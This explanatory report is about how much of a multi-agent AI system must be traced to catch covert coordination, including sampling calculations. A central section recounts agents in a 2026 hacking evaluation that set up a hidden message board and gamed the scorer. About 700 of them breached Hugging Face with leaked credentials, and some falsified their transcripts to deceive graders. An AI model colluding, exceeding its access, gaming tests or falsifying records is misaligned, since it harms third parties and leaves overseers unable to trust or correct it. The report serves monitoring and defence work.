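# How much of a multi-agent system's activity must be traced to catch rare dangerous coordination

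## What a trace of a multi-agent system records

Distributed tracing records the path that one request takes through a software system with many programs. One click on a website can set off work in dozens of programs on different machines, each of which keeps its own log. With tracing, every program attaches the same identifier to its records of the work it does for that click, so an engineer can later put the records in order and find the slow or faulty program. Engineers developed the method for ordinary web services and now also use it on multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents share a task or work side by side. An *agent* here is an AI model that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or calling on other agents.

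Recording everything is expensive, so operators of large services usually keep only a small sample of their traces. A sample is enough to find slow pages, but it is much less clear that it is enough to catch rare cases of agents acting together to do harm. How much an operator would have to record depends first on what a trace contains and what it leaves out.

### One task, three agents and a tool

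*How to Trace Multi-Agent AI Swarms with Jaeger v2* (Galliart, 2026) describes a coding system whose typical run starts several agents, including a planner, an implementer and a reviewer. To see how such a system produces a trace, suppose a user asks it to fix a billing program that miscalculates some invoice totals.

The program that receives the request creates a trace ID, a long number that no other request shares, and opens a *span*, the record of one operation. In the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common standards and software for tracing, a span holds a name, a start and end time, the ID of its parent span, a status, and any other details the programmer attaches. The first span has no parent and is the root of the trace. The planner then opens a span under the root. When the planner delegates the fix to the implementer, it also sends the trace ID and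 the ID of its current span. These IDs are the *trace context*, and every handoff must include them, whether from planner to implementer, from implementer to the tool that runs the tests, or from planner to reviewer.

| Span | Parent | Written by | Operation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | request handler | handle the request | 0–410 |
| 2 | 1 | planner | plan and delegate the fix | 2–405 |
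| 3 | 2 | implementer | edit the billing code | 30–290 |
| 4 | 3 | test tool | run the tests | 210–280 |
| 5 | 2 | reviewer | check the change | 295–400 |

All five spans have the same trace ID, and the parent column is enough to rebuild the tree. That tree is the *trace*, the linked record of everything that programs and agents did for one request or task. If the implementer had not passed the context to the test tool, span 4 would still exist, but it would have a new trace ID and no parent, and nothing in it would link it to the invoice fix.

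A *transcript* is the record of one agent's run, with its messages, tool calls, results and, if the operator keeps it, the agent's written reasoning. The trace above spans three transcripts but might not include any of their text.

### The traceparent header

For calls over the web, trace context has a standard form. The World Wide Web Consortium, the body that sets web standards, laid it down in W3C's *Trace Context* (2021). The calling program adds a header named "traceparent" to its request, and one of the specification's own examples has this value:

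`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

Hyphens separate the four fields:

- `00` is the version of the format.
- `4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736` is the trace ID, 16 bytes written as 32 hexadecimal characters.
- `00f067aa0ba902b7` is the parent ID, which identifies the caller's span.
- `01` holds eight one-bit flags, of which the current version uses only the last, the "sampled" bit.

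When the sampled bit is 1, the caller may have recorded the request. The same header with `00` at the end means the caller did not record it. The sampled bit is a recommendation that the receiving program may ignore, partly because it cannot always trust the caller. A program that takes part in the trace copies the trace ID into its outgoing calls and puts the ID of its own span in the parent field.

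### Why operators keep only some traces

In *head sampling*, the software decides at the start of a request whether to record it, before the outcome is known. In the most common form, according to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* guide, the software uses the trace ID and a target rate, such as 5%, to decide whether to keep or drop each trace whole.

In *tail sampling*, the software records and collects every request and decides at the end which traces to keep. The operator can keep every trace that contains an error, but must store all the data until the software decides.

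The main reason to sample traces is to save money. W3C calls recording every incoming and outgoing request "prohibitively expensive" under load. A small sample can also represent typical behaviour well. OpenTelemetry suggests that operators consider sampling from about 1,000 traces a second, or where most traffic is healthy and varies little, and notes that in high-volume systems 1% or less can represent the rest very accurately. But while a sample of 100 checkouts from 10,000 gives a fair picture of the average, it will probably miss the one that went wrong in an unusual way. OpenTelemetry's guide lists missed critical information among the drawbacks of sampling.

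Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions* advises operators to capture 100% of traces for security-critical operations and to sample high-volume routine ones. This works when the operator knows in advance which operations are critical. If agents coordinated through routine operations, only a sample of that activity would be traced.

### How agent traces differ from those of ordinary services

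A span from an ordinary service consists mostly of short, structured values, such as a status code, a duration or the name of a database table, but much of what matters about an agent is in free text. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logging framework that records agents on three levels: the agent program's method calls, with their timing and outcome; prompts, the model's answers and, where the provider exposes it, the model's reasoning; and the agent's interactions with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and file access. Every record carries a trace ID and a span ID, so a reader can go from a line of reasoning to the action that followed it. Even this framework stores summaries of many arguments and results instead of the full values. The paper does not test whether the extra records help anyone catch misbehaviour.

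Agent runs are also fewer and longer than web requests. A busy web service handles thousands of near-identical requests a second and finishes most of them in a fraction of a second. A company's agents may take on a few hundred tasks a day, each involving a long series of model calls and tool calls, and some tasks last for hours. The statistical case for sampling is weaker for agents because no run represents another well. OpenTelemetry lists very low volume, tens of small traces a second or fewer, as a reason not to sample. Many agent systems fall below that rate, but their traces are large.

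Agents also hand off work differently. A web call has a header that can hold the trace context, but agents also use message queues, shared files and shared memory, and a note in a shared folder has no header. AWS warns that the program that takes a message off a queue frequently starts a new trace. It recommends adding a correlation ID, a second identifier that the application creates and copies into every message, so that the messages can still be linked when the trace ID changes.

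### What agent platforms export in late 2026

Tools from different companies can read each other's traces only if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define such names for agents. They include spans for creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool, with fields for the agent's ID, the conversation's ID, the model and the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). A program that follows the conventions leaves out the messages themselves unless the operator asks for them.

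These conventions are not settled. They still had "Development" status in May 2026, according to the database company Greptime (2026), whose version history lists changes in each release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to their own repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reported in November that fitting them to each new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time. The project is testing whether a team of agents can do much of that work, with engineers reviewing the result. An operator who runs agents from several frameworks can therefore expect uneven records.

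Vendors have begun to build trace export into their agent platforms. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta on 14 October 2026 that sends every agent turn, model call and tool use to the customer's own monitoring software, with its duration, token counts and IDs. By early November, the supported destinations included the data company Databricks, according to *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (Daws, 2026). Salesforce also has a beta, and its *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* lists turns, messages, model calls and actions among the exported data.

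A trace's contents depend as much on the software's default settings as on its features. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a subagent's spans appear under the parent agent's tool call, so a whole chain of delegation forms one trace. With propagation enabled, the software also passes the trace context to every shell command the agent runs. Export is off by default. When turned on, it includes durations, model names and tool names, but omits the text the agent reads and writes unless the developer opts in. If the receiving server is down, the agent keeps running and the software drops the records without reporting an error, unless the developer has turned on diagnostics. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes the audit export for Claude in Microsoft's office programs, which records much more, including prompts,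 tool inputs and outputs, and references to documents.

Vendors also differ in how much activity one trace covers. In AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, a "trace" is a single cycle of request and response, and a "session" is the whole interaction. A task with forty cycles would produce forty traces in AgentCore, while another system might record it as one. Keeping 10% of traces can therefore mean keeping full records of a tenth of all tasks, or scattered fragments of nearly all of them.

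### Harmful coordination, collusion and their lookalikes

*Harmful coordination* means that two or more agents act together towards a harmful result, whether or not they hide it. *Collusion* is the narrower case in which the coordination serves the agents involved, or an aim they share, against the purpose their operator gave them. The literature uses the term similarly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) applies it to autonomous agents that cooperate in an undesired manner. The paper borrows from economics the distinction between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they only watch and match each other's moves. Its example of tacit collusion is a set of simulations by Calvano and colleagues, in which independent pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without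 exchanging messages. Even a complete trace of those programs would contain prices but no agreement.

Collusion looks much like ordinary teamwork from outside. The planner, implementer and reviewer in the billing example divide the work, exchange messages and rely on each other's results, and colluding agents would do the same. The difference is what the operator wanted, which no span records. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem and judge that current detection algorithms struggle with the nuance it requires.

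Accidents can also look like dangerous coordination. Suppose the planner misreads the request, the implementer follows the faulty plan, and the reviewer checks the result against that same plan. All three agents have contributed to the harm, but none of them was working towards it. This is closer to miscoordination, which Idowu and colleagues, following earlier work by Hammond and colleagues, list as a separate kind of failure from collusion and conflict.

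A second invented case shows how hard these can be to tell apart. On Monday a user asks agent A to speed up the billing program's tests. Agent A deletes the slowest one, which checks the rounding of large invoices, and explains that it took forty seconds to run. On Tuesday another user asks agent B to tidy up the invoice code. Agent B's version rounds large invoices upwards, which overcharges customers, but the remaining tests all pass and agent B reports success.

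Each transcript looks innocent, and comparing them still leaves two possible explanations. A deleted test may have let an honest mistake through, or the agents may have coordinated through a note that agent A left in the project's shared folder on Monday and agent B read on Tuesday before it worked on the code. To tell which happened, a reader would need the text of the note and a record of agent A writing it and agent B opening it.

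The two requests have different trace IDs even though no program lost a header, because tracing is designed to give each request its own ID. A correlation ID would not have linked them either, since an application copies it only along the handoffs that its developers know about. To connect Tuesday's request to Monday's, an investigator would have to search all traces for activity on the same file, which is possible only if the spans include file names. Covert coordination will often take this form, because agents on separate requests can affect each other through anything they share. Separately run OpenAI agents did so in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

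If the operator of the billing system says "we trace everything", that may refer to what the system *records*. If the developer had turned on the Agent SDK's export but had not opted in to text, the record would show that agent B used a tool to read a file, but would not include the note. To catch the overcharging, the system must also *link* the two days, which it can fail to do even if it stores every word of both transcripts. A person or monitoring program must then *read* the two traces together, or the overcharging would go on even if both traces were complete and joined by the name of the shared file.

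## Trace coverage, and what it was in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

*Trace coverage* is the share of relevant activity that an operator records. A figure such as "95% coverage" means little until someone states what it is 95% of. In a multi-agent system there are at least four possibilities:

- Coverage of agents is the share of agents whose runs leave a transcript or trace.
- Coverage of channels is the share of the routes between agents, such as messages, shared files and databases, that the operator records.
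- Coverage of events is the share of what happens during a run that appears in its record.
- Coverage of links is the share of the connections between runs that a reader can reconstruct afterwards.

These can differ widely. Suppose a company runs 40 coding agents for a week and keeps all 40 transcripts, so its coverage of agents is 100%. It logs the queue the agents use to message each other, but not the shared folder, test database or code comments where they can also leave things for each other, so it records one channel in four. During the week, agents act 200 times on something another agent left in the folder. The transcripts show commands such as "run the setup script" but not which files the script opened, so a reader can connect only four of the 200 cases to the agent that left the file, which is 2% coverage of links through the folder.

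The company would know it had 40 transcripts but would not know about the 200 cases. An operator can count the records it has, but it must estimate what it failed to record. Outside investigators made such an estimate after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What the agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each ExploitGym task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". The fullest outside account of the incident that followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises going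 through the records.

From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. It meant to isolate them from each other, but they all installed software through the same internal package repository, Artifactory. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Stuck agents looked for a way to cheat, noticed signs of other agents in Artifactory and began to leave messages in its cache. The main message board started late on 8 July. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. By the end of 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

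In the first hours, the agents used the board mostly to find valid solutions to the tasks, but by 10 July most messages were about fooling the test. The agents had quickly learned to compute the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. Others hoped that data held by Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. On 11 July about 700 agents took part in an attack that broke into the company's servers. Many runs stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. This was collusion in the strict sense, because the agents shared the aim of getting a passing score, which ran against the purpose of the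 test.

OpenAI had seen part of this pattern before the attack. It reports that on 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning its research network. Responders linked the scan to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After a further compromise, OpenAI replaced that copy of Artifactory on 6 July, erasing the message board, and resumed the evaluations the next day.

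OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, but it had focused them more on internal coding work than on research workloads such as these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate knowing how the attack had unfolded, so it is probably optimistic. If it is even roughly right, the transcripts already held enough evidence to raise the alarm, and the gap was in *reading coverage*, the share of recorded activity that a person or a model examines.

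### What was on the board

On 20 July OpenAI copied the part of the cache that held the main board. The copy contained about 20 million files and directories, and 1,200,597 of them began with "zz", the prefix that agents put on their messages. Wijk and colleagues sorted these entries by content:

| Content | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fragments of 5,855 files | 1,048,169 |
| Information and ideas | 37,597 |
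| Questions and requests | 19,327 |
| Results | 6,753 |
| Coordination, such as "hold" or "go" | 3,854 |
| Automated logs | 3,146 |
| Uncategorised, probably mostly file fragments | 81,751 |

The agents split each file into many entries, often hundreds or thousands, so file fragments make up 87% of the total. The five message categories total 70,677 entries. If the copy had lost all of these and nothing else, it would still have held 94% of the entries. An investigator who measured coverage in entries would have rated that record excellent, even though it contained almost nothing that the agents said to each other.

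Counting messages is better, but it weights every message equally. At the height of the attack, roughly 60% of the traffic on the board concerned Hugging Face, but the share was about 90% among messages that an AI classifier had rated highly important. The post with the credentials was a single message, and a record that is 93% complete could easily lack it.

The investigators examined the 18.8 million entries without the prefix only indirectly, working with an OpenAI researcher and relying partly on a random sample selected by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models. Most of the entries related to cheating on the tests but did not look like deliberate communication. A second large board under another prefix is therefore unlikely, but a sample could have missed a few hundred messages.

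### Tracing 100 messages back to their authors

The board showed what the agents had written, under names they chose for themselves. The investigators needed an agent's transcript to learn why it wrote something or what it did next. OpenAI at first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face, the board or the vulnerabilities the agents used.

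This way of choosing transcripts missed most of the attack activity. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack. They found the author of only three of those 15 in their transcripts, while a more detailed search by OpenAI found the author of six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with 2,000 random messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of these to an author in the set. Because the search also missed some authors who were in the set, OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

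For the investigators' third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym runs of 7 to 13 July for the board's address and handed over all 1,196 transcripts that contained it. Of these, 1,074 came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol. This set partly overlapped with the earlier one, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts.

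The larger set added detail and also changed the investigators' understanding of what had happened. They had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. The larger set also revealed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

The investigators then tested the new set in the same way, with 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding files. An AI model searched every transcript for the action that wrote each message. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent that sent the message, or whose script probably sent it, but not the action. For one, it found no agent. (The breakdown in the appendix adds up to 101, so one of its small rows is probably too high by one.) Some of the missing actions happened after the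 agent's transcript ended. In one case, a background program the agent had started was still posting about three and a half hours later. Two other actions were lost when the agent's container, the closed environment it ran in, reset and erased its recent history.

Wijk and colleagues estimate from this that agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain "a bit over 90%" of it. The difference is activity by known agents during parts of their runs that are missing from the record. A separate estimate, based on how much running time the resets destroyed, put this missing activity at 3–4%, which is consistent with the other two figures.

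"Well over 95%" is slightly stronger than a sample of 100 can support on its own. By the usual binomial calculation, 93 successes in 100 are compatible with a true share of 86% to 97%, and 99 in 100 with a share of about 95% or more. The test also counts agents in proportion to how much they posted, so it could not include an agent that read the board and acted on what it found but never posted. The search for the board's address would probably have found that agent's transcript.

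If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, the 1,300 transcripts covered fewer than 7% of the agents launched. The missing transcripts hardly affect the study of the board, since most agents never found it, but they greatly limit what anyone can learn about what else the agents were doing that week.

Links were harder to recover than actions. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for the actions in between, so the investigators estimated these from moments when an agent saw the time. In about 139,000 test cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

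To find out which agents had acted on whose messages, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out, from each stretch of transcript, the five most important messages that an agent wrote and the ten most important that it read. They then matched the two lists. This maps only the influences that one model considered important, so it does not support a percentage like the 93 in 100 for authorship. The resulting database held about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, which the investigators regard as an overcount, partly because it included messages that agents tried and failed to post.

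All of this reading depended on AI models and cost about $400,000. The investigators ran twelve searches over every transcript, each for one kind of behaviour, so in one sense they covered everything, but humans read only selected passages. The investigators found their AI assistants often unreliable, and could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them about the attack, in which it had taken part.

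### Records that the agents falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls that the agents deliberately falsified, so the record differs from what happened. The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had captured the flag honestly, so they put a good deal of effort into altering them. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in altering transcripts, and over 15% of the assignments from one leading organiser concerned this. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, however, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

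The falsifications the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot. They found no case in which an agent had gone back and changed an earlier part of the real transcript, though many agents wanted to. The agents made no attempt to disguise their written reasoning, and some celebrated in it when a test worked. The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the search missed several cases the investigators knew of from other work, and a more thorough falsification might leave nothing to find.

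OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed in tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with the transcripts it gave the investigators, which contained false outputs. OpenAI and the investigators may be referring to different logs or different sets of runs.

A falsified transcript entry still counts toward coverage, because coverage measures how much of the activity has a record, not whether the record is accurate. To check accuracy, an operator needs a second record that the agent could not access.

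### Channels that nobody searched

The "well over 95%" figure has a more serious weakness than its sample size. OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for the main board's address, and the investigators then tested the collection using messages from that same board. If a group of agents had met elsewhere and never mentioned the board, it would have been missing from both the transcripts and the test, and the result would still have been 99 in 100.

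Such channels existed. The agents' first board that week was in a different part of Artifactory and was already active about five hours before the main one. Agents also passed files to each other through outside services and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues say that this estimate matches their understanding but that they did not investigate it carefully. Their transcript scans suggest that the other channels carried only a small minority of the relevant communication, but most of the scanned transcripts are from agents that used the main board.

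One of the twelve searches looked for communication outside the main board and found several examples. It missed another channel, which turned up in a search for agents trying to delete or change messages. Because investigators found that channel while looking for something else, there are probably others they did not find.

The figures apply to 7–13 July. Agents had been using improvised boards since May, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before Artifactory was replaced on 6 July. OpenAI also reports that agents broke further into its own systems on 19 July, outside the period it had set for the investigation.

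To better test for unknown channels, the investigators could have read a random sample of all the runs launched that week, including runs that didn't mention the board, and looked for signs of contact with other agents. Even a few hundred transcripts would have put some limit on how common such contact was elsewhere. The investigators asked for a broader set of data in early August, but OpenAI said it would take substantial additional time to put together, and they eventually received a narrower set than they had proposed.

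### Estimating what both searches missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch roughly equals the share of the whole population they marked. The method is called *capture-recapture*, and in principle it also works for counting incidents in a set of traces.

Suppose two teams search a month of traces for collusion, each in its own way. Team A finds 60 cases and team B finds 50, and 30 cases are on both lists. Team B has found 30 of A's 60 cases, so its method seems to catch about half of what is there. If its 50 cases are half of the total, the total is about 100. As a formula:

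estimated total = (cases found by A × cases found by B) ÷ cases found by both = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together the teams have found 80 different cases (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 are still undiscovered. This estimate depends on the strong assumption that the searches are independent, meaning that team B is just as likely to find a case that A missed as one that A found.

In practice, some cases are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 cases, but both teams mostly catch agents that discuss their plans openly. Their lists might then have 45 cases in common instead of 30. The formula gives 60 × 50 ÷ 45, or about 67. The teams have found 65 different cases, so they would conclude that they had missed two when they had missed 35. The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on coding agents and B on research agents, they might share only ten cases, and the formula would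 give 300.

A shared blind spot is worse because the teams can't detect it from their numbers. If both teams search only one message board, they may accurately estimate that it has 100 cases, but their estimate will be the same whether other channels have no cases or a thousand.

Applied to the Hugging Face transcripts, the formula gives an estimate of about 1,900 relevant transcripts, or 600 more than the investigators had. The two sets contained about 285 and exactly 1,196 transcripts, with about 1,300 distinct transcripts between them, so they had roughly 180 in common. But the total of 1,300 is rounded, and if the true number were 50 lower or higher, the estimate would be about 1,500 or 2,600. More importantly, both searches included the board's address among their terms, so they were not independent and were prone to miss the same transcripts, which was the gap that most needed checking.

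Independent searches need different kinds of evidence, such as transcripts for one and network records for the other. In July 2026 the nearest thing to a second search was Hugging Face's examination of its own servers, which did not require knowing that the message board existed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. But Hugging Face could see only the agents that reached its servers, and would have missed agents that coordinated on something else.

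## How the chance of detection depends on the sampling rate

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases searchers overlooked in existing records. An operator that samples traces also misses cases whose records it never kept. If its software picks traces at random, the operator can calculate in advance what share of cases it should expect to miss this way. The calculations below assume that the records are accurate and that the monitor recognises every case visible in the kept traces. Real monitors miss some of these cases, so the results are upper limits on the chance of detection.

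### Evidence in a single trace

Suppose an agent copies a password into a file for another agent to find, and its trace plainly shows this. The software keeps each trace with probability p, so it loses this one with probability 1 − p. If the same thing happens in m separate traces and the software decides on each one independently, it loses all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The operator therefore catches at least one with probability

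1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

At 1% sampling, the chance of recording at least one occurrence is 1% if there is a single occurrence, 10% if there are ten and 63% if there are a hundred. For a 95% chance, the probability of missing all m occurrences, 0.99ᵐ, must be at most 0.05. This requires m to be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 occurrences. The same chance requires 29 occurrences at 10% sampling and five at 50%. For low sampling rates p, the required number is approximately 3 ÷ p.

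A 1% sample will therefore eventually reveal coordination that keeps recurring, but it is a poor way to catch coordination that does its damage the first time it happens.

The m occurrences have to be in separate traces. If an agent leaves 40 notes during one long run recorded as a single trace, the software keeps all 40 notes or none, so m is 1. If a platform splits the same run into 40 traces, a 1% sample has a 33% chance of including at least one note, though probably without the context that explains it.

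### Evidence spread over several traces

In the billing example, agent A deleted a test on Monday and agent B introduced the overcharging on Tuesday. Each trace looks innocent alone, so the operator needs both. If the software keeps each trace independently with probability p, it keeps both with probability p². At a 10% sampling rate, it keeps both traces 1% of the time, only one 18% of the time, which gives the operator no reason for suspicion, and neither 81% of the time.

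When detection requires k traces, the chance of having all of them at sampling rate p is pᵏ. The sampling rate needed for a given chance of success is therefore the k-th root of that chance. For a 95% chance of catching a pair of agents that acts once, p must be √0.95, or about 97.5%, which leaves only 2.5% of traces uncollected. For a group of five whose traces are all necessary, p must be about 99%, which leaves only 1% uncollected.

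Repetition raises the chance of detection less when the evidence is spread across several traces than when a single trace is enough. If a group coordinates m times, producing k new traces each time, and each trace is sampled independently with probability p, the chance of capturing at least one complete set is 1 − (1 − pᵏ)ᵐ. A pair producing one trace each would have to coordinate 299 times for a 95% chance at 10% sampling, and about 30,000 times at 1%.

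All this applies when the software permanently discards the traces it doesn't sample. An operator that stores every trace and samples only which ones to read can go back and find the other trace of a pair. If it reads 10% of traces, it has a 19% chance of reading at least one of the two. But that trace has to look odd enough for someone to follow it up, and neither trace in the billing example does.

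### Large groups

Detection is much more likely when any single member's trace would reveal the plan. For a group of g members and a sampling rate of p, the chance of keeping at least one of their traces is 1 − (1 − p)ᵍ. At 1% sampling, the operator would have about a 39% chance of noticing a group of 50. It would almost certainly notice a group of 1,200, roughly the number of agents on the July 2026 message board. It would keep about 12 of their traces on average, and would miss all of them only about six times in a million.

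Many cases probably fall in between. One trace might contain a strange instruction that a reader would put down to a confused agent, until the same instruction turned up in a second trace. Suppose the group has 50 members and the operator needs any two of their traces. At 10% sampling:

- The chance of keeping none is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.
- The chance of keeping exactly one is 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹, or 2.9%.
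- The chance of keeping two or more is what remains, about 97%.

The same calculation at 1% sampling gives only 9%.

| Traces needed | 1% sampling | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular trace | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| All of five | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001% | 3% | 59% |
| Any two of 50 | 9% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Any one of 50 | 39% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

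A 10% sample will therefore rarely catch two agents that coordinate carefully, but it is very likely to catch a large group that coordinates carelessly. To choose a sensible rate, an operator needs some idea of which case it is worried about.

### Sampling by a shared identifier

The losses in the "all of" rows come from deciding independently whether to keep each record. Network engineers had the same problem when they tried to trace the routes of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. If each router picks packets at random, hardly any packet is picked by every router on its route, so the engineers can rarely reconstruct a full path.

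Duffield and Grossglauser (2001), in *Trajectory Sampling for Direct Traffic Observation*, proposed that every router should make the same choice about whether to report a packet. Each router applies the same hash function to the packet's content, giving a result that looks random but is always the same for the same input. If the result falls in a chosen range, the router reports a short label for the packet, computed with another hash. The routers leave out fields that change on the way, such as the counter that drops by one at each stop, so either every router on the path reports the packet or none does.

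Sampling with a shared hash takes no more data than choosing packets independently on each link. In one of the engineers' examples, a network has 100 links of 10 gigabits per second and can spare 10 megabits per second for reports, which is enough to sample about 3,840 packets per link per second. On a full link, that is roughly one packet in 217. With the shared hash, the engineers get the complete path of one packet in 217. If each link chose packets independently at the same rate, they would get the complete path of about two in a trillion packets that cross five links.

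*Consistent sampling* means making the same keep-or-drop decision for all records that share an identifier. It raises the chance of keeping a complete trace from pᵏ to p. Head sampling by trace ID works this way, which is why it keeps or drops a trace whole. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021) describes a scheme that also lets programs use different rates. All spans of a trace share one random number between 0 and 1, and each program records its span if the number is below its own rate. The chance of a complete trace is then the lowest of those rates. If the planner samples at 50%, the implementer at 20% and the test tool at 5%, the operator gets complete records of 5% of traces, compared with 0.5% if the three sampled independently.

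An operator could apply the same idea across traces by hashing the project name instead of the trace ID, and so keep every trace from, say, one project in ten. Both halves of the billing case belong to one project, so the chance of keeping both would rise from 1% to 10%.

However, consistent sampling can drop all of a group's records at once. Suppose 50 agents in one project are colluding and any one trace would expose them. Independent 1% sampling catches them with probability 39%, but sampling 1% of projects catches them with probability 1%. Consistent sampling is better for small groups whose traces must be read side by side, and worse for large groups that any one member's trace could expose.

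It also requires an identifier that the software can find in every relevant record when it decides whether to keep a trace, and a covert group doesn't supply one. The agents in the billing case shared a note in a folder, but nobody knew before Tuesday that the note connected them. Hashing every file name wouldn't solve this. If the software kept a trace whenever any file the agent opened fell in a 1% sample of names, an agent that opened 200 files would have an 87% chance of being recorded. The operator would record most of the activity of such agents and still miss agents that communicated through a database or a website. Agents that worked out a fixed rule could also avoid being recorded.

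### What an empty sample rules out

Reading a random sample of traces and finding nothing is also informative. Suppose a share q of all traces contain a case. A random trace is clean with probability 1 − q, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which an empty sample would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

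q ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical *rule of three*, an operator who finds no dangerous coordination in 300 random traces can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all traces contain any. With 3,000 clean traces, the limit is 0.1%.

A monitor with sensitivity s flags only a fraction s of the cases it reads, so q × s replaces q and the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × s). If the monitor catches 60% of cases, 3,000 traces without a confirmed alarm give a limit of 0.17%. A company with a million traces a month could still have almost 1,700 cases a month.

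If investigators had read 300 random transcripts from the July 2026 incident and found no sign of contact outside the known boards, they could have estimated that at most about 1% of the agents had made such contact, or 200 agents if OpenAI launched 20,000.

The rule is much weaker when detection requires two transcripts. Suppose all 20,000 agents had been working in secret pairs, and a reader could recognise a pair only by seeing both members' transcripts. A random sample of 300 transcripts would contain no complete pair about 11% of the time, so finding none would not rule out even this extreme case with 95% confidence. The expected number of complete pairs in the sample grows with the square of the sampling rate, so reading ten times as many transcripts would capture about a hundred times as many pairs. If a sample of 3,000 contained no complete pair, we could conclude with 95% confidence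 that there were at most about 133 pairs among all the agents.

### Spikes and port scans in sampled network traffic

Engineers who look for attacks on large networks have had to work with sampled data for decades, and they have measured how much sampling impairs detection. They distinguish between sampling single packets and sampling whole *flows*, which are the sets of packets that make up each connection. A packet is roughly comparable to a span, and a flow to a trace. The comparison is imperfect because many of these detectors use only packet headers or summary statistics, while an agent's transcript can contain its plan in plain English.

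Mai, Chuah and colleagues (2006), in *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?*, ran detectors on complete traffic recordings from a large American internet provider, then ran them again on samples of the same recordings. One recording covered 17 hours and included known denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. A detector that looks for sudden jumps in the number of new connections found 21 in the full recording. When the researchers kept one packet in 10, it found 19 of them. At one in 100 it found six, and at one in 1,000 it found one.

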